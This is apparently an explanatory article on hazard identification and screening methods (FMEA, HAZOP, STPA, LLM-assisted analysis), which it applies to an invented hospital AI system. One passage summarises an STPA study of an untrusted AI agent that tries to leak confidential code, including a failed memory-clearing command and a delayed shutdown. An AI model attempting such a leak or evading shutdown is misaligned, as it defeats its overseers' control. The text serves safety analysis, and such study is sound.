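# Hazard Identification and Screening for AI Systems

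## What counts as a hazard, and what screening does

Hazard identification is the part of a safety analysis in which engineers list the things that could make a system fail. They then screen the list, using stated criteria to drop some hazards and keep the others for detailed study. Chemical plants, dams and nuclear reactors need this work, and so does an artificial intelligence (AI) system that people depend on. A flood at a data centre, a severed cable or a tampered image file can stop such a system or make it give wrong answers.

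Nuclear safety has the most developed rules. By the mid-1990s, operating US nuclear plants had assessed their exposure to earthquakes, external floods, internal fires, high winds and accidents on nearby transport routes and industrial sites. Interest in such hazards grew again after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a combination of external hazards far exceeded what the operator and the regulator had expected. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which came out of that interest, surveys practice in six countries and several international bodies. The vocabulary and order of work in nuclear rules carry over to other systems more easily than the numerical limits, which apply only to reactors.

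An invented hospital will serve as the example throughout. It sends its medical scans to an AI model in a remote data centre. The model marks where it finds signs of disease on each scan, and a radiologist reads the marked scan and writes the diagnosis. The hospital most wants to prevent wrong diagnoses and diagnoses that come too late.

### From hazard to loss

A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm or the loss of an important function. An *external hazard* originates outside the system's boundary and may be natural, accidental or deliberate. An *initiating event* disturbs normal operation and could lead to an accident. The *loss of concern* is the outcome the analysis is meant to help prevent, such as damage to a reactor's core or, for the hospital, a wrong or late diagnosis.

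The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds a useful step between hazard and initiating event. Its 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* defines a *hazard event* as the hazard at a stated severity. Earthquakes are a hazard, and earthquakes that shake the ground at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 times the acceleration of gravity are hazard events. Analysts typically take the initiating event to be a manual shutdown of the plant for the weakest of these, and a loss of the plant's outside power supply for the other two. For the hospital, river flooding is a hazard, half a metre of water around the data centre is a hazard event, and the loss of power to the servers is an initiating event. The loss of concern occurs if a stroke patient's scan then waits too long for a reading.

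*Risk* adds numbers to this chain. Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, ties risk to the probability and severity of a hazard becoming reality. Her paper, Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complains that people who write about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. The NRC's glossary illustrates the arithmetic with a parachutist. The jump from the aeroplane is the initiating event. If the main chute opens, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, everything depends on the reserve chute, and if that fails too the jumper dies. In general:

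frequency of the loss = frequency of the initiating event × probability of the loss, given that event

Suppose, with invented figures, that the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps and that the reserve fails in one of every 100 such emergencies. The probability of death on each jump is then 1 in 100,000, and a club that makes 100 jumps a year should expect 0.001 deaths a year. The first number is a probability, which has no unit, and the second is a frequency, an expected count per year. The NRC warns that people confuse the two terms. When an analysis starts from a hazard, the matching term is the *conditional probability of loss*, which is the probability of the loss of concern given that the hazard has occurred.

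External hazards deserve separate treatment because they can defeat several protections at once. For example, a flood could take out both a data centre's main power supply and the backup generator in its basement. An analyst who treated the two failures as independent and multiplied their small probabilities would get a far too low estimate of the risk of losing both.

### Official definitions differ

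The NRC defines a hazard as anything that could cause an undesired event or condition "that leads to equipment damage". The 2022 edition of the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safety and security glossary defines it more broadly, as the potential for harm or other detriment, or "a factor or condition that might operate against safety". The broader definition suits AI better, because an AI system can become unsafe without any damage to equipment. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner whose images are slightly darker, and the model begins to miss small tumours. Every server is running and nothing has broken, so the darker images are hardly a hazard in the NRC's sense, though they plainly are in the IAEA's.

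Definitions of screening also differ, though less. The NRC describes a process that separates what an analysis should include from what it should exclude. The IAEA and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, both stress eliminating the less significant factors. EPRI's *Terms and Definitions* describes a systematic process for removing external hazards that pose no credible risk to a specific site.

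The Nuclear Energy Agency does not regard such variation as a severe limitation, but it warns that analysts and decision makers may misunderstand one another. In an example from the NRC, some documents count fires and floods inside the plant as "internal events", some exclude them, and others use the phrase without defining it. When the phrase is undefined, readers cannot tell whether anyone has analysed the fires.

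The definition of "external" is the least stable of all. Under the IAEA's 2022 definition, an external hazard originates outside both the site boundary and the activities that the operator controls. A 2010 IAEA guide, quoted in Disaster Risk Gateway's *(External) Hazards*, defined it by location alone. If the hospital owns and runs a backup generator on a plot across the road, a fire in that generator is external under the 2010 definition but not under the 2022 one, because the hospital controls the generator.

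American usage has also shifted. Engineers once drew the boundary between internal and external events around the individual piece of equipment, so a flood from a burst pipe in the next room counted as external. The NRC now draws it around the plant, so the same flood is internal. One exception is loss of outside power, which by convention still counts as internal unless another external event causes it, even though the power lines run far beyond the plant.

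### The layers of an AI system

An AI system has no single obvious fence, so it helps to divide it into layers before drawing one.

| Layer | In the hospital example | A hazard that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | The data hall, its cooling and its grid connection | A river flood |
| Hardware | The servers and their chips | Heat, after the cooling stops |
| Network | The link between hospital and data centre | A digger that cuts the cable |
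| Data and sensors | The scanner and the image files | A scanner update that changes the contrast |
| Model | The trained model and the software that runs it | An attacker who replaces the model file |
| Users | The radiologists who read the marked scans | An epidemic that empties the department |

Which of these hazards are external depends on which organisation is doing the analysis. The company that runs the data centre will probably draw its boundary at the edge of the site, so the river is outside and the cooling pumps are inside. The firm that trained the model may draw its boundary around only the model and its software, which makes a failed cooling pump and a scanner with new settings external hazards. The hospital's boundary includes the scanner and the radiologists but not the data centre, so any hazard that arises at the data centre is external.

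Each of these organisations could carefully list its own external hazards, and all three lists could still omit the cable if each organisation assumed that another was responsible for it. A nuclear site is less prone to this mistake because it has one operator and one fence. It is safer for the hospital to start from the diagnosis and draw one boundary around everything the diagnosis depends on before looking for external hazards. The cable then falls inside the system, and the digger counts as an external hazard.

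### Threats to the system and harm from the system

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as preventing the environment, often an attacker, from harming the system. She uses *threat* as a security term for an undesirable event that can affect the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. She concludes that threat modelling, a security method for working out who might attack a system and how, may be less appropriate than safety methods for exploring the harm an AI model does.

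The distinction is sound, but a single accident can involve both harm to the system and harm caused by it, and Khlaaf herself notes that threats can lead to hazards. Suppose an attacker alters a brain scan so that a bleed no longer shows. The system is harmed first, because its data have lost their integrity. The model then detects no bleed, the radiologist trusts it, and the hospital sends home a patient who needed surgery. A flood can also harm a patient, without any attacker, by making the system unavailable and delaying the reading of a scan. External hazard analysis has to trace the consequences all the way through, because a flooded server room matters to the hospital mainly for its effect on patients.

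Some harm has no external cause. A model can work as its makers intended and still miss a disease in a type of patient that was rare in its training data. Khlaaf's main criticism of AI safety work is that it equates safety with a system working as intended, when the intended behaviour can itself do damage. A list of external hazards such as floods, cable cuts and attackers would not reveal that problem, so developers need a separate analysis of the risks that come from the model.

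### Four steps from a long list to a short one

The European project ASAMPSA_E set out the work in a form that other fields can borrow. The project dealt with probabilistic safety assessment, the calculation of how often accidents would occur at a plant and what would follow. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, on the European Commission's research portal, European countries seemed likely to benefit from harmonised practice or technical exchange in this field, with a focus on external hazards and other high-impact events. The project's methodology report of 2017 has four steps:

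1. **Identify.** The analysts list all the events and hazards that could apply to the plant and its site, along with their combinations, and apply qualitative criteria. An inland data centre can strike tsunamis from its list here.
2. **Estimate frequencies.** Each remaining hazard or combination gets an initial frequency, which may be deliberately pessimistic, and the analysts apply quantitative criteria.
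3. **Assess impact and set bounds.** The analysts work out what each hazard could do. They use *bounding analysis*, a deliberately pessimistic estimate which shows that the true risk is no higher. They then drop the hazard, place it in a group under an event that covers it, or retain it.
4. **Analyse what remains.** The retained events, including those that stand for a group, get a full probabilistic analysis at a suitable level of detail.

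To put invented figures on the flood example, suppose the river reaches the data centre once in 1,000 years. In step 3, the analysts make the worst-case assumption that every such flood leads to a late diagnosis, so they set the conditional probability of loss at 1. The frequency of loss from these floods then cannot exceed 0.001 a year. If the hospital can tolerate that frequency, the analysts screen out the flood without studying doors, pumps or spare servers. If it cannot, they study these in step 4 and may find that only one flood in fifty leads to the loss, which lowers the frequency to 0.00002 a year. The tolerable frequency is a separate decision, and limits set for reactors do not determine it for a hospital.

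The order saves effort because the questions that take little work come first, and only a few hazards reach those that take more. A report for the NRC on external events instead divides the same work into three stages: identification with initial screening, bounding analysis, and detailed risk analysis.

Step 2 fits some hazards to AI better than others. Khlaaf points out that hardware components fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, while software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or something similar can remove. A flood has a frequency in the ordinary sense. For the scanner update, the relevant frequency is how often such updates arrive, because the model may misread every image after one.

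### Three types of screening

The Nuclear Energy Agency sorts the grounds for dropping a hazard into three types. In *deterministic screening*, analysts drop a hazard based on standard practice, judgement or regulation, typically because it cannot apply to the facility, such as a tsunami at an inland site.

*Absolute frequency screening* excludes any hazard rarer than a fixed cutoff. The agency gives the example of a meteorite more than five kilometres across, which might hit the Earth once in 20 million years. An analyst may choose to ignore anything less frequent than that. The rule is simple to apply, but it doesn't account for how well the particular plant would withstand the hazard.

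*Relative screening* takes account of a plant's own design. Analysts calculate the conditional probability of loss for that plant and compare it with a threshold. The NRC does this to separate minor inspection findings from serious ones. For the hospital, a ten-minute power cut could be trivial at a data centre with good batteries and serious at one without them, although both have cuts equally often. This method requires someone who knows the design well enough to do the calculation.

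Regulators can also keep the work finite without screening. German nuclear rules generally have no screening criteria. Instead, they specify how a plant must take each hazard into account, from earthquakes to the crash of a particular type of fighter jet. This prevents anyone from dismissing a listed hazard, but it depends on the rule-writers having worked out the requirements beforehand. But for natural hazards other than earthquake, flood, wind and snow, the rules require only that plants consider them, without specifying how.

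### Why the two errors are unequal

Screening can keep a hazard that should be dropped or drop one that should be kept, and the second error is harder to detect. If the hospital's analysts wrongly keep, for example, hail on the data centre's roof, somebody spends two weeks studying it and finds that it hardly matters. If they drop the cable, no later step reconsiders it. The final estimate of risk is then too low, and readers can't tell from the number that a hazard was left out.

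Nuclear rules place the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude a hazard. The Canadian standard, as summarised by the Nuclear Energy Agency, requires methods for dropping a contributor to risk to be demonstrably conservative, and analysts must justify both the method and each use of it. The main American standard requires analysts to confirm every exclusion with a *walkdown*, an on-foot inspection of the plant and its surroundings, and to document it. A hospital that rents computing power in a distant data centre may have no right to inspect the site, and would then have to rely on the data centre's own evidence.

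Analysts still need to screen some hazards out. If they keep two hundred, they will study each one thinly, including the five that matter. *Graded approach for initiating event selection in a facility hazard analysis*, a paper on a US Department of Energy site for nuclear explosive operations in Nevada, accepts that a comprehensive risk analysis needs a complete set of initiating events, and presents systematic screening as the way to achieve this while keeping the analysis efficient. That seems the right balance, with analysts keeping doubtful hazards and removing only those that clearly don't matter, with a written reason for each removal.

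The written reason is also useful because an exclusion can stop being valid. EPRI's *Methods/Screening and Prioritization* describes the usual results as a snapshot in time that analysts may have to revisit if the climate, land use or nearby industry changes. The hospital's results could go out of date sooner than a reactor's. A new scanner, a new version of the model or a move to another data centre can each invalidate the analysts' reasons for dropping a hazard, and without a record of those reasons they would not know which exclusions to reopen.

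## How hazards are found

Screening can only sort hazards that someone has already listed. Analysts build the list from existing knowledge, such as published hazard lists, site data and records of past incidents, or by working out how the system's parts, flows and decisions could lead to the loss of concern. The second method can also find hazards that have never occurred, which records mostly miss, provided the analysts describe the system correctly.

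### Lists, site data and incident records

A generic hazard list is a checklist for a whole class of systems. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the European machinery directive, whose first annex lists machine-related hazards. In a *preliminary hazard analysis*, analysts go through such a list and ask which entries could matter for the design they are assessing. The hospital's analysts could borrow headings from a nuclear list, such as earthquakes, external floods, high winds and transport accidents, and have a first draft within an hour.

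Site data make the headings of a generic hazard list specific. Flood maps show whether the river can reach the data centre, and the grid company's records show how often the power fails there. From a planning notice for new houses along the cable's route, analysts can learn that there will be digging near the cable, which they could not learn from the generic list.

Incident records add evidence of what has actually gone wrong, but they have gaps. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* notes that incident-reporting systems in cancer treatment address risks only after they occur, and that underreporting often limits them. Some hazards are probably missing from the records more often than others. A hospital's log might list ten power cuts, which everybody notices, but no tumours missed after a scanner update, because nobody has connected the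 missed tumours with the update.

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, treats hazard identification as work that continues after a system enters service. Designers look for hazards in the requirements, the design data and the finished system. Operators then use data from real operation to look for hazards the designers missed. At the hospital, staff could do this by comparing the model's marks with the final diagnoses every month.

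### A hazard list written for AI

Schnitzer and colleagues at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich tried to write a generic list of AI hazards. Its 24 entries come from research on safety, ethics, security and other subjects. They define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system being unable to keep performing its intended function, so most entries are mistakes or weaknesses in development. Examples are incorrect data labels, a poor choice of model, and overfitting, in which a model follows its training data so closely that it becomes unreliable on new data.

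Each entry has a place on three axes:

- **When to act.** The hazard belongs to one or more of five stages, from scoping and data preparation through modelling and deployment to maintenance.
- **How to act.** Developers can measure a technical hazard such as overfitting. A socio-technical hazard such as discriminatory data also needs a judgement about values, and a procedural hazard such as missing documentation needs someone to review the work.
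- **Where to act.** Some hazards sit in the software, and others in the wider application, which includes the hardware and the surroundings.

This list would help the hospital's analysts with only some of their hazards. "Data drift", meaning that the inputs come to differ from the training data, covers the darker images from the new scanner. But no entry covers a flood, a power cut or a severed cable, and the only hardware entry is about having enough computing power. No entry deals directly with a correct result that arrives too late.

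Users of the list first keep only the hazards that can arise at the current stage of development. Domain experts and data scientists then drop those that do not matter for the particular use and record why. Schnitzer and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault that can start wildfires. They simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for a total of four hours over three sessions, and they present four of the 24 hazards. They dropped discriminatory bias because the network reads only voltage and current. They also dropped deliberately altered inputs because they judged that an attack would take extreme effort, but they kept noisy measurements for testing.

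Excluding bias seems reasonable, but excluding attackers is harder to justify without a threat model. The exercise makes it plausible that a team can follow the procedure, but it cannot show whether 24 entries are enough, since nobody analysed the same network by another method.

One later list, by Yu and colleagues, sorts transport hazards by the degree of automation. Human operators bring fatigue, lost skills and bad intent, while full automation brings hazards from how the system interacts with its surroundings. Shared control brings all of these, plus hazards from the interaction between person and machine. The hospital shares control, so its analysts should add to their list the hazard that a radiologist trusts the marks too readily. Another list, a taxonomy for the probabilistic risk assessment of AI, extends the generic approach to general-purpose models.

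### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts list a system's parts, name the ways each could fail (its *failure modes*), and trace each failure to its effect on the whole system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes FMEA as a bottom-up evaluation of all the component failures and their impact.

They then rate each failure mode. *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology* names the three usual ratings as severity, occurrence and detectability. Many teams score each from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. A 10 stands for the worst harm, the most frequent failure, or the failure that staff are least likely to notice in time. With invented scores, part of the hospital's table might look like this:

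| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generator | Does not start in a power cut | No marked scans until the grid returns | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
| Network cable | Breaks | Scans queue at the hospital | 7 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| Scanner | Produces darker images | The model misses small tumours | 8 | 4 | 9 | 288 |

The scanner ranks far above the other rows because nobody would notice the problem. But the ranking only helps if someone thought to include the scanner's row. An analyst who asks "how could this part fail?" may well leave it out, because the scanner is working to its new specification.

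The product is also a rough measure. A failure with a severity of 10 and other scores of 2 and 2 gets the same 40 as one with a severity of 2 and other scores of 4 and 5, although the first could kill a patient and the second is a nuisance. Teams therefore need to consider severity separately, and they cannot read the product as a probability.

Another weakness of FMEA, which matters more for external hazards, is that it usually examines one part at a time. The main power supply and the generator get separate rows, which can hide their shared exposure to a flood. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), who work on radiotherapy planning software, also call the method time-consuming and heavily dependent on expert experience.

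### HAZOP and its guide words

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) is a systematic examination of a planned or existing process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or make the process inefficient. Chemical engineers developed it for plants where liquids and gases flow through pipes, but a team can apply it to anything that flows, including medical images.

The team divides the process into short sections and writes down what should happen in each one. It then applies a fixed set of *guide words* to each description to produce deviations. The standard words are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*, and teams add *early*, *late*, *before* and *after* where timing matters. For every deviation that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, what protection already exists and whether more is needed.

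Suppose the hospital intends one section to deliver each scan to the model complete, unaltered, under the right patient's name and within five minutes.

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | The scan does not arrive | A digger cuts the cable |
| More | Scans arrive faster than the servers can process them | A backlog clears after a power cut |
| Less | The image has less contrast than before | A scanner update |
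| As well as | The file also holds another patient's images | A mistake in an export program |
| Part of | Some slices of the scan are missing | The connection drops halfway |
| Reverse | Left and right change places | A new file format |
| Other than | The scan carries the wrong patient's name | A typing error at reception |
| Late | The scan arrives after an hour | Congestion on the network |

The guide words make the team consider late and altered scans even if no part has failed. The row for *more* also shows that the return of power can cause problems of its own, which FMEA would probably miss.

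The result depends heavily on how the team words the intention. If the team had written only that "each scan reaches the model", the word *less* would probably not have led anyone to consider the scan's contrast. Because a HAZOP team looks for departures from what the designers intended, it can also overlook harm that occurs when the system works as designed, such as when a patient has a disease the model never learned to recognise.

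### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on Nancy Leveson's argument that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with inadequate control and unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FMEA, which begins with a broken component.

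The method has four steps. In the first, analysts name the *losses* that the people involved want to avoid, and then the hazards that could lead to them. The method's handbook, quoted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), defines a hazard as "a system state or set of conditions" that leads to a loss in a worst-case environment. A flood is not a hazard in this sense, because it is part of the environment. For the hospital, the hazards are that an urgent scan waits unread and that a radiologist relies on misleading marks. Analysts then reverse each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that no urgent scan may wait more than thirty minutes.

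In the second step the analysts draw the *control structure*, which shows each controller (a person, team or program), the instructions it gives and the feedback it receives. At the hospital, a technician changes the scanner's settings. The computer desk watches a status page from the data centre and can switch the department to reading scans without the model. The analysts must also decide whether the model controls the radiologist. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) considers the same question for a medical alarm. The system constrains physicians' decisions if they must act on the alarm, but the alarm is only feedback if they may ignore it.

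The third step identifies *unsafe control actions*. The analysts take every instruction in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazardous state. For the desk's instruction to read without the model, they might write:

| The instruction is | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Missing | The link fails, and urgent scans wait for a model that cannot receive them |
| Given when it does harm | The desk switches during an epidemic, when too few radiologists are at work to read unmarked scans in time |
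| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The desk switches two hours into the failure |
| Applied for too long or too short a time | The desk returns to the model while its servers are still unstable |

In the fourth step, the analysts look for the *causal scenarios*, also called loss scenarios, behind each unsafe action. For example, the desk might leave urgent scans waiting because a cable is broken but the status page correctly shows that every server is running. The desk then wrongly believes the system is working, and has no way to see how long the oldest scan has been waiting. An alarm for overdue scans would fix this, and would work equally well after a power cut, a software fault or another cause that nobody had listed.

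STPA identifies the problem of darker images by examining the technician's instruction to install an update. That instruction is unsafe if nobody has tested the model on the new images. The technician may not know that the model depends on contrast, and the firm that trained the model may not know about the update, even though everybody has done their job correctly. STPA does little to show how often an update arrives or a generator fails, so analysts need other sources for frequencies.

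### The same three problems under each method

The differences are clearest when the methods face the same problems. The table assumes competent analysts who apply each method in its usual form.

| Method | Power cut at the data centre | Changed scanner setting | Late result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and records | Easy to find, with a frequency from outage records | Found if the list includes data drift or someone reported a case | Visible in the logs, often without a cause |
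| FMEA | Found in detail, down to the part that fails | Easy to miss, because the scanner has not failed | Found when a breakdown causes the delay |
| HAZOP | Found as a cause of "no scan" | Found if the written intention covers contrast | Found directly through the word *late* |
| STPA | Found as part of a scenario, with little electrical detail | Found through the technician's instruction and the missing notice | Found in the first step, as a hazardous state |

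The methods differ most on the scanner setting. It resembles what vehicle engineers call a triggering condition, a condition in the environment that causes hazardous behaviour in a system that has not broken down. For a hospital with time for only two approaches, records and STPA are a good pair because their weaknesses overlap least. The hospital would still need an electrical engineer to examine the data centre's power supply part by part.

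### Trials of STPA on AI systems

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA's concepts fit AI by applying them to three real projects: a regression model in the Netherlands meant to warn clinicians of sepsis in premature babies; a program being developed in Canada that learns how much insulin to give each diabetic patient; and a set of image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author carried out the analyses, and the co-authors reviewed them. She had the least information about the sepsis model, from a preliminary meeting and a published paper, and the most about the image generators, from eight interviews and a 15-person workshop.

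The researchers drew three system boundaries for each of the three cases and a control diagram for each boundary, nine in all. The losses went beyond injury and, for the sepsis model, included a physician's loss of credibility and a patient's loss of privacy. The main types of unsafe action were malfunctions (such as a false alarm), poor design decisions or misuse, and communication failures within an organisation. In all three cases, one cause was that teams in charge of different parts of development had no feedback loop between them. For example, developers often use data that another group collected earlier, and the two groups may never talk. An analyst who inspected only the finished model would be unlikely to discover the missing feedback loop.

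Rismani and colleagues conclude that STPA needs only a few adaptations for AI, which they set out in a guideline called PHASE. Four graduate students tried an early draft of the guideline. Rismani and colleagues accept that the language of control and feedback describes joint decisions poorly, that the analysts' values shape the result, and that the work takes expertise and time. They also warn that a poor analysis could give outsiders false assurance. Their cases show that one careful analyst can use the method on quite different systems, but the study did not test whether a second analyst would draw the same diagrams and find the same hazards.

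Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. He found that in 2025 the frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards but described no systematic method. He applied STPA to a published scenario in which such a company lets an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness run research experiments and wants to stop it from leaking confidential code. He listed six losses and 18 initial hazards, followed one of each through the remaining steps, and then chose four unsafe control actions to examine for causes.

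Several of the causes were organisational. In one scenario, staff detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company is under competitive pressure to finish a project and the security team lacks the authority to insist on it. In another, a software bug causes a command to clear the agent's memory to fail, and no check confirms whether it worked. Mylius argues that unstructured discussion may miss such factors and that addressing them would strengthen the published safety argument for the same scenario.

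That comparison somewhat favours STPA because the earlier argument was a sketch, not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius says other systematic methods might produce similar findings. He worked from a written description of an imagined deployment, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

He cites a result from real operations at Google, where two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, but people who know which incidents occurred can easily overestimate what an earlier analysis would have revealed.

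### Language models as hazard analysts

These methods take so much labour that researchers have begun to hand parts of them to large language models (LLMs). STPA suits this because it breaks the work into small, repetitive questions. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails, and identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses took the model only a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

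People then supervised the merging of the 1,159 hazards into 50. Hong and colleagues found some of the results surprising and useful, such as the hazard that the app recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas. But they present the exercise as an illustration and had no reference list of hazards for the app, so the numbers measure output rather than accuracy. With more than a thousand items on the list, people also have to spend their effort sorting hazards instead of finding them.

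Tetteh and colleagues ran their STPA tool with models from five vendors and obtained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. These too are counts, and a long list may be padded. To help with completeness, the tool creates a blank for each of the four types of unsafe action for every instruction in the control structure, and the model must either fill the blank or explain why that type does not apply. However, the model also writes the control structure, with no such safeguard, so if it leaves out the hospital's scanner technician, the tool creates no blanks for the technician's decisions.

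In another test, Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the tool itself and compared the results with 29 principles for safe use they had already drawn up. A pair of strong models recovered 18 of the 21 principles about the content of an analysis and all 8 about the surrounding machinery. A weaker pair recovered 12 of the content principles and 3 of the machinery principles. The choice of model can therefore greatly affect what an analysis covers. However, the scoring program looked for characteristic wording, so it could credit a phrase without checking the reasoning behind it.

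*Recall* measures completeness as the share of the true items that an analyst finds, and *precision* is the share of the analyst's items that are true. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports both for automated STPA. Recall levelled off at around 92% for all the models. Precision and the combined score fell steadily as the researchers added more rounds of extraction, because the extra rounds mostly added false items. Further rounds of checking could remove some of these. The task was also easier than a real analysis in one important way, because the answers had to come from a single document, so a hazard that the document did not mention could not count as missing.

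LLMs can sometimes help people find more hazards. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, describes a study in which ChatGPT identified failure modes that human analysts had missed. The model proposed failure modes, and experts were responsible for checking and ranking them.

The largest of these tests shows why experts should keep that control. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses that certified engineers had produced for car projects. All concern the same malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for, but the road, weather, speeds and other traffic vary. Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 of the cases to nine LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked each to describe the hazardous event, say who was at risk and then rate the danger. Another LLM scored the descriptions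 against the engineers' versions, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 180 outputs.

The models usually identified the people at risk. They were much worse at explaining how the accident would unfold, with a best score of 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one example, the engineers described a car that gains speed on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's version had a straight road and left out the distance. The scenario as printed in the paper gives the distance but not the slope, so part of the low score may reflect details the models were not given.

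Rating the danger was even harder. Engineers combine severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether people can avoid the harm) into a safety class, which determines how strict the later safety requirements are. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on macro-F1, which balances precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

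For screening, the errors that matter most are those that miss a hazard. The models wrongly assigned no safety class to 14.9% of the cases that the engineers had given one. This rose to 41.0% when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first. For the most serious class in the collection, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A model that made such errors while screening would drop hazards that need study, and its explanations might reassure a reviewer. These results cover one malfunction in one industry, and newer models may do better. Until a test shows that they do, a hospital could reasonably let an LLM add hazards to the list but not remove them.

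### Whether a list can be complete

No method can prove that a hazard list is complete. Checking directly for omissions would already require a complete list to compare it with. Systematic methods still depend on the description they start from. STPA can cover every instruction in a diagram, and HAZOP can cover every guide word for a written intention, but neither can guarantee that the diagram or the intention is right. Mylius argues that high assurance is impossible without a systematic method, but even if he is right, such a method may not be enough.

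Analysts can still look for gaps in a hazard list, for example by checking it against incidents its writers did not use, taken from the hospital's later records or from other hospitals. Any incident the list does not cover is evidence of a gap. If the list covers twenty incidents in a row, the analysts have some reason to be confident that it includes the common hazards, but little reason to be confident about hazards too rare to have been recorded.

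Another way is to give the same system to two teams that do not talk to each other. Biologists use a similar approach to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. For hazards:

estimated total = hazards found by team A × hazards found by team B ÷ hazards found by both

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 24 in common. Team B has found 24 of team A's 40, or 60%. If it found the same share of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total, since 30 is 60% of 50. Together the teams found 46 different hazards, so about four are still missing.

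The calculation depends on recognising when two descriptions refer to the same hazard. Tetteh and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared analyses by different models. Their first program matched items by their labels and reported total disagreement over controllers that differed only in name. A later version compared the words in each item, but its match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than that of a program that compared meanings. If the hospital's analysts recognised only 12 of the 24 shared hazards, they would estimate a total of 100 and spend weeks looking for hazards that do not exist.

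The estimate also assumes that the two teams' findings are independent, which they seldom are. Both teams will find the flood and may both overlook the scanner update, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. The estimate is therefore better treated as a minimum. None of the AI studies described here gave one system to two independent human teams. The closest figure comes from Wu and colleagues, whose pairs of engineers agreed on about 90% of annotations before a senior colleague settled the rest. Those engineers were reviewing existing analyses, and people working from scratch would probably agree less.

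Two teams are more independent if they start from different information. At the hospital, radiologists could work from missed diagnoses while outside engineers work from the control structure. If both groups asked the same language model for ideas, their lists would probably overlap more, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that few hazards were left to find.

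## Screening by distance, severity, warning time and inclusion

By the end of the search, the hospital's list might have a hundred entries. Analysts can usually drop many of them without working out how often they occur. They do this with *qualitative criteria*, which are based on where a hazard arises, what it could damage and how quickly it develops.

The IAEA's *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) for Applications*, a 2016 guide for nuclear plants, states these criteria in detail. The Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of the Canadian standard N290.17 gives a shorter version.

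| Reason for dropping the hazard | IAEA wording, paraphrased | Canadian wording, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | It cannot occur close enough to the plant to affect it | The nearest place it can occur is too far away to affect the plant |
| Impact | At any severity, it neither leads to an initiating event nor degrades a safety system | It cannot start a transient, meaning a disturbance of normal operation |
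| Severity | Its worst possible case would do less damage than an event the design already covers, and would affect the same equipment in the same way | It could do no more damage than the hazards the design already covers |
| Warning time | It develops slowly, and analysts can show with high confidence that staff could prepare and carry out a response in time | Staff would have enough time to remove the threat or respond adequately |
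| Inclusion | The definition of another hazard covers it | The definition of another hazard covers it |

The IAEA treats the first two rows as one criterion. It accepts "no impact" for an external hazard only if the hazard does not apply to the plant's location, because a hazard that can reach the plant might damage it if severe enough. It also applies the severity criterion only to hazards that are statistically independent of the others still on the list.

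### Distance

A hazard can be screened out by distance if it is too far away to affect the system, even if it is common elsewhere. For example, if the hospital's data centre stands on a wide plain with no steep ground within 20 kilometres, no landslide can reach it.

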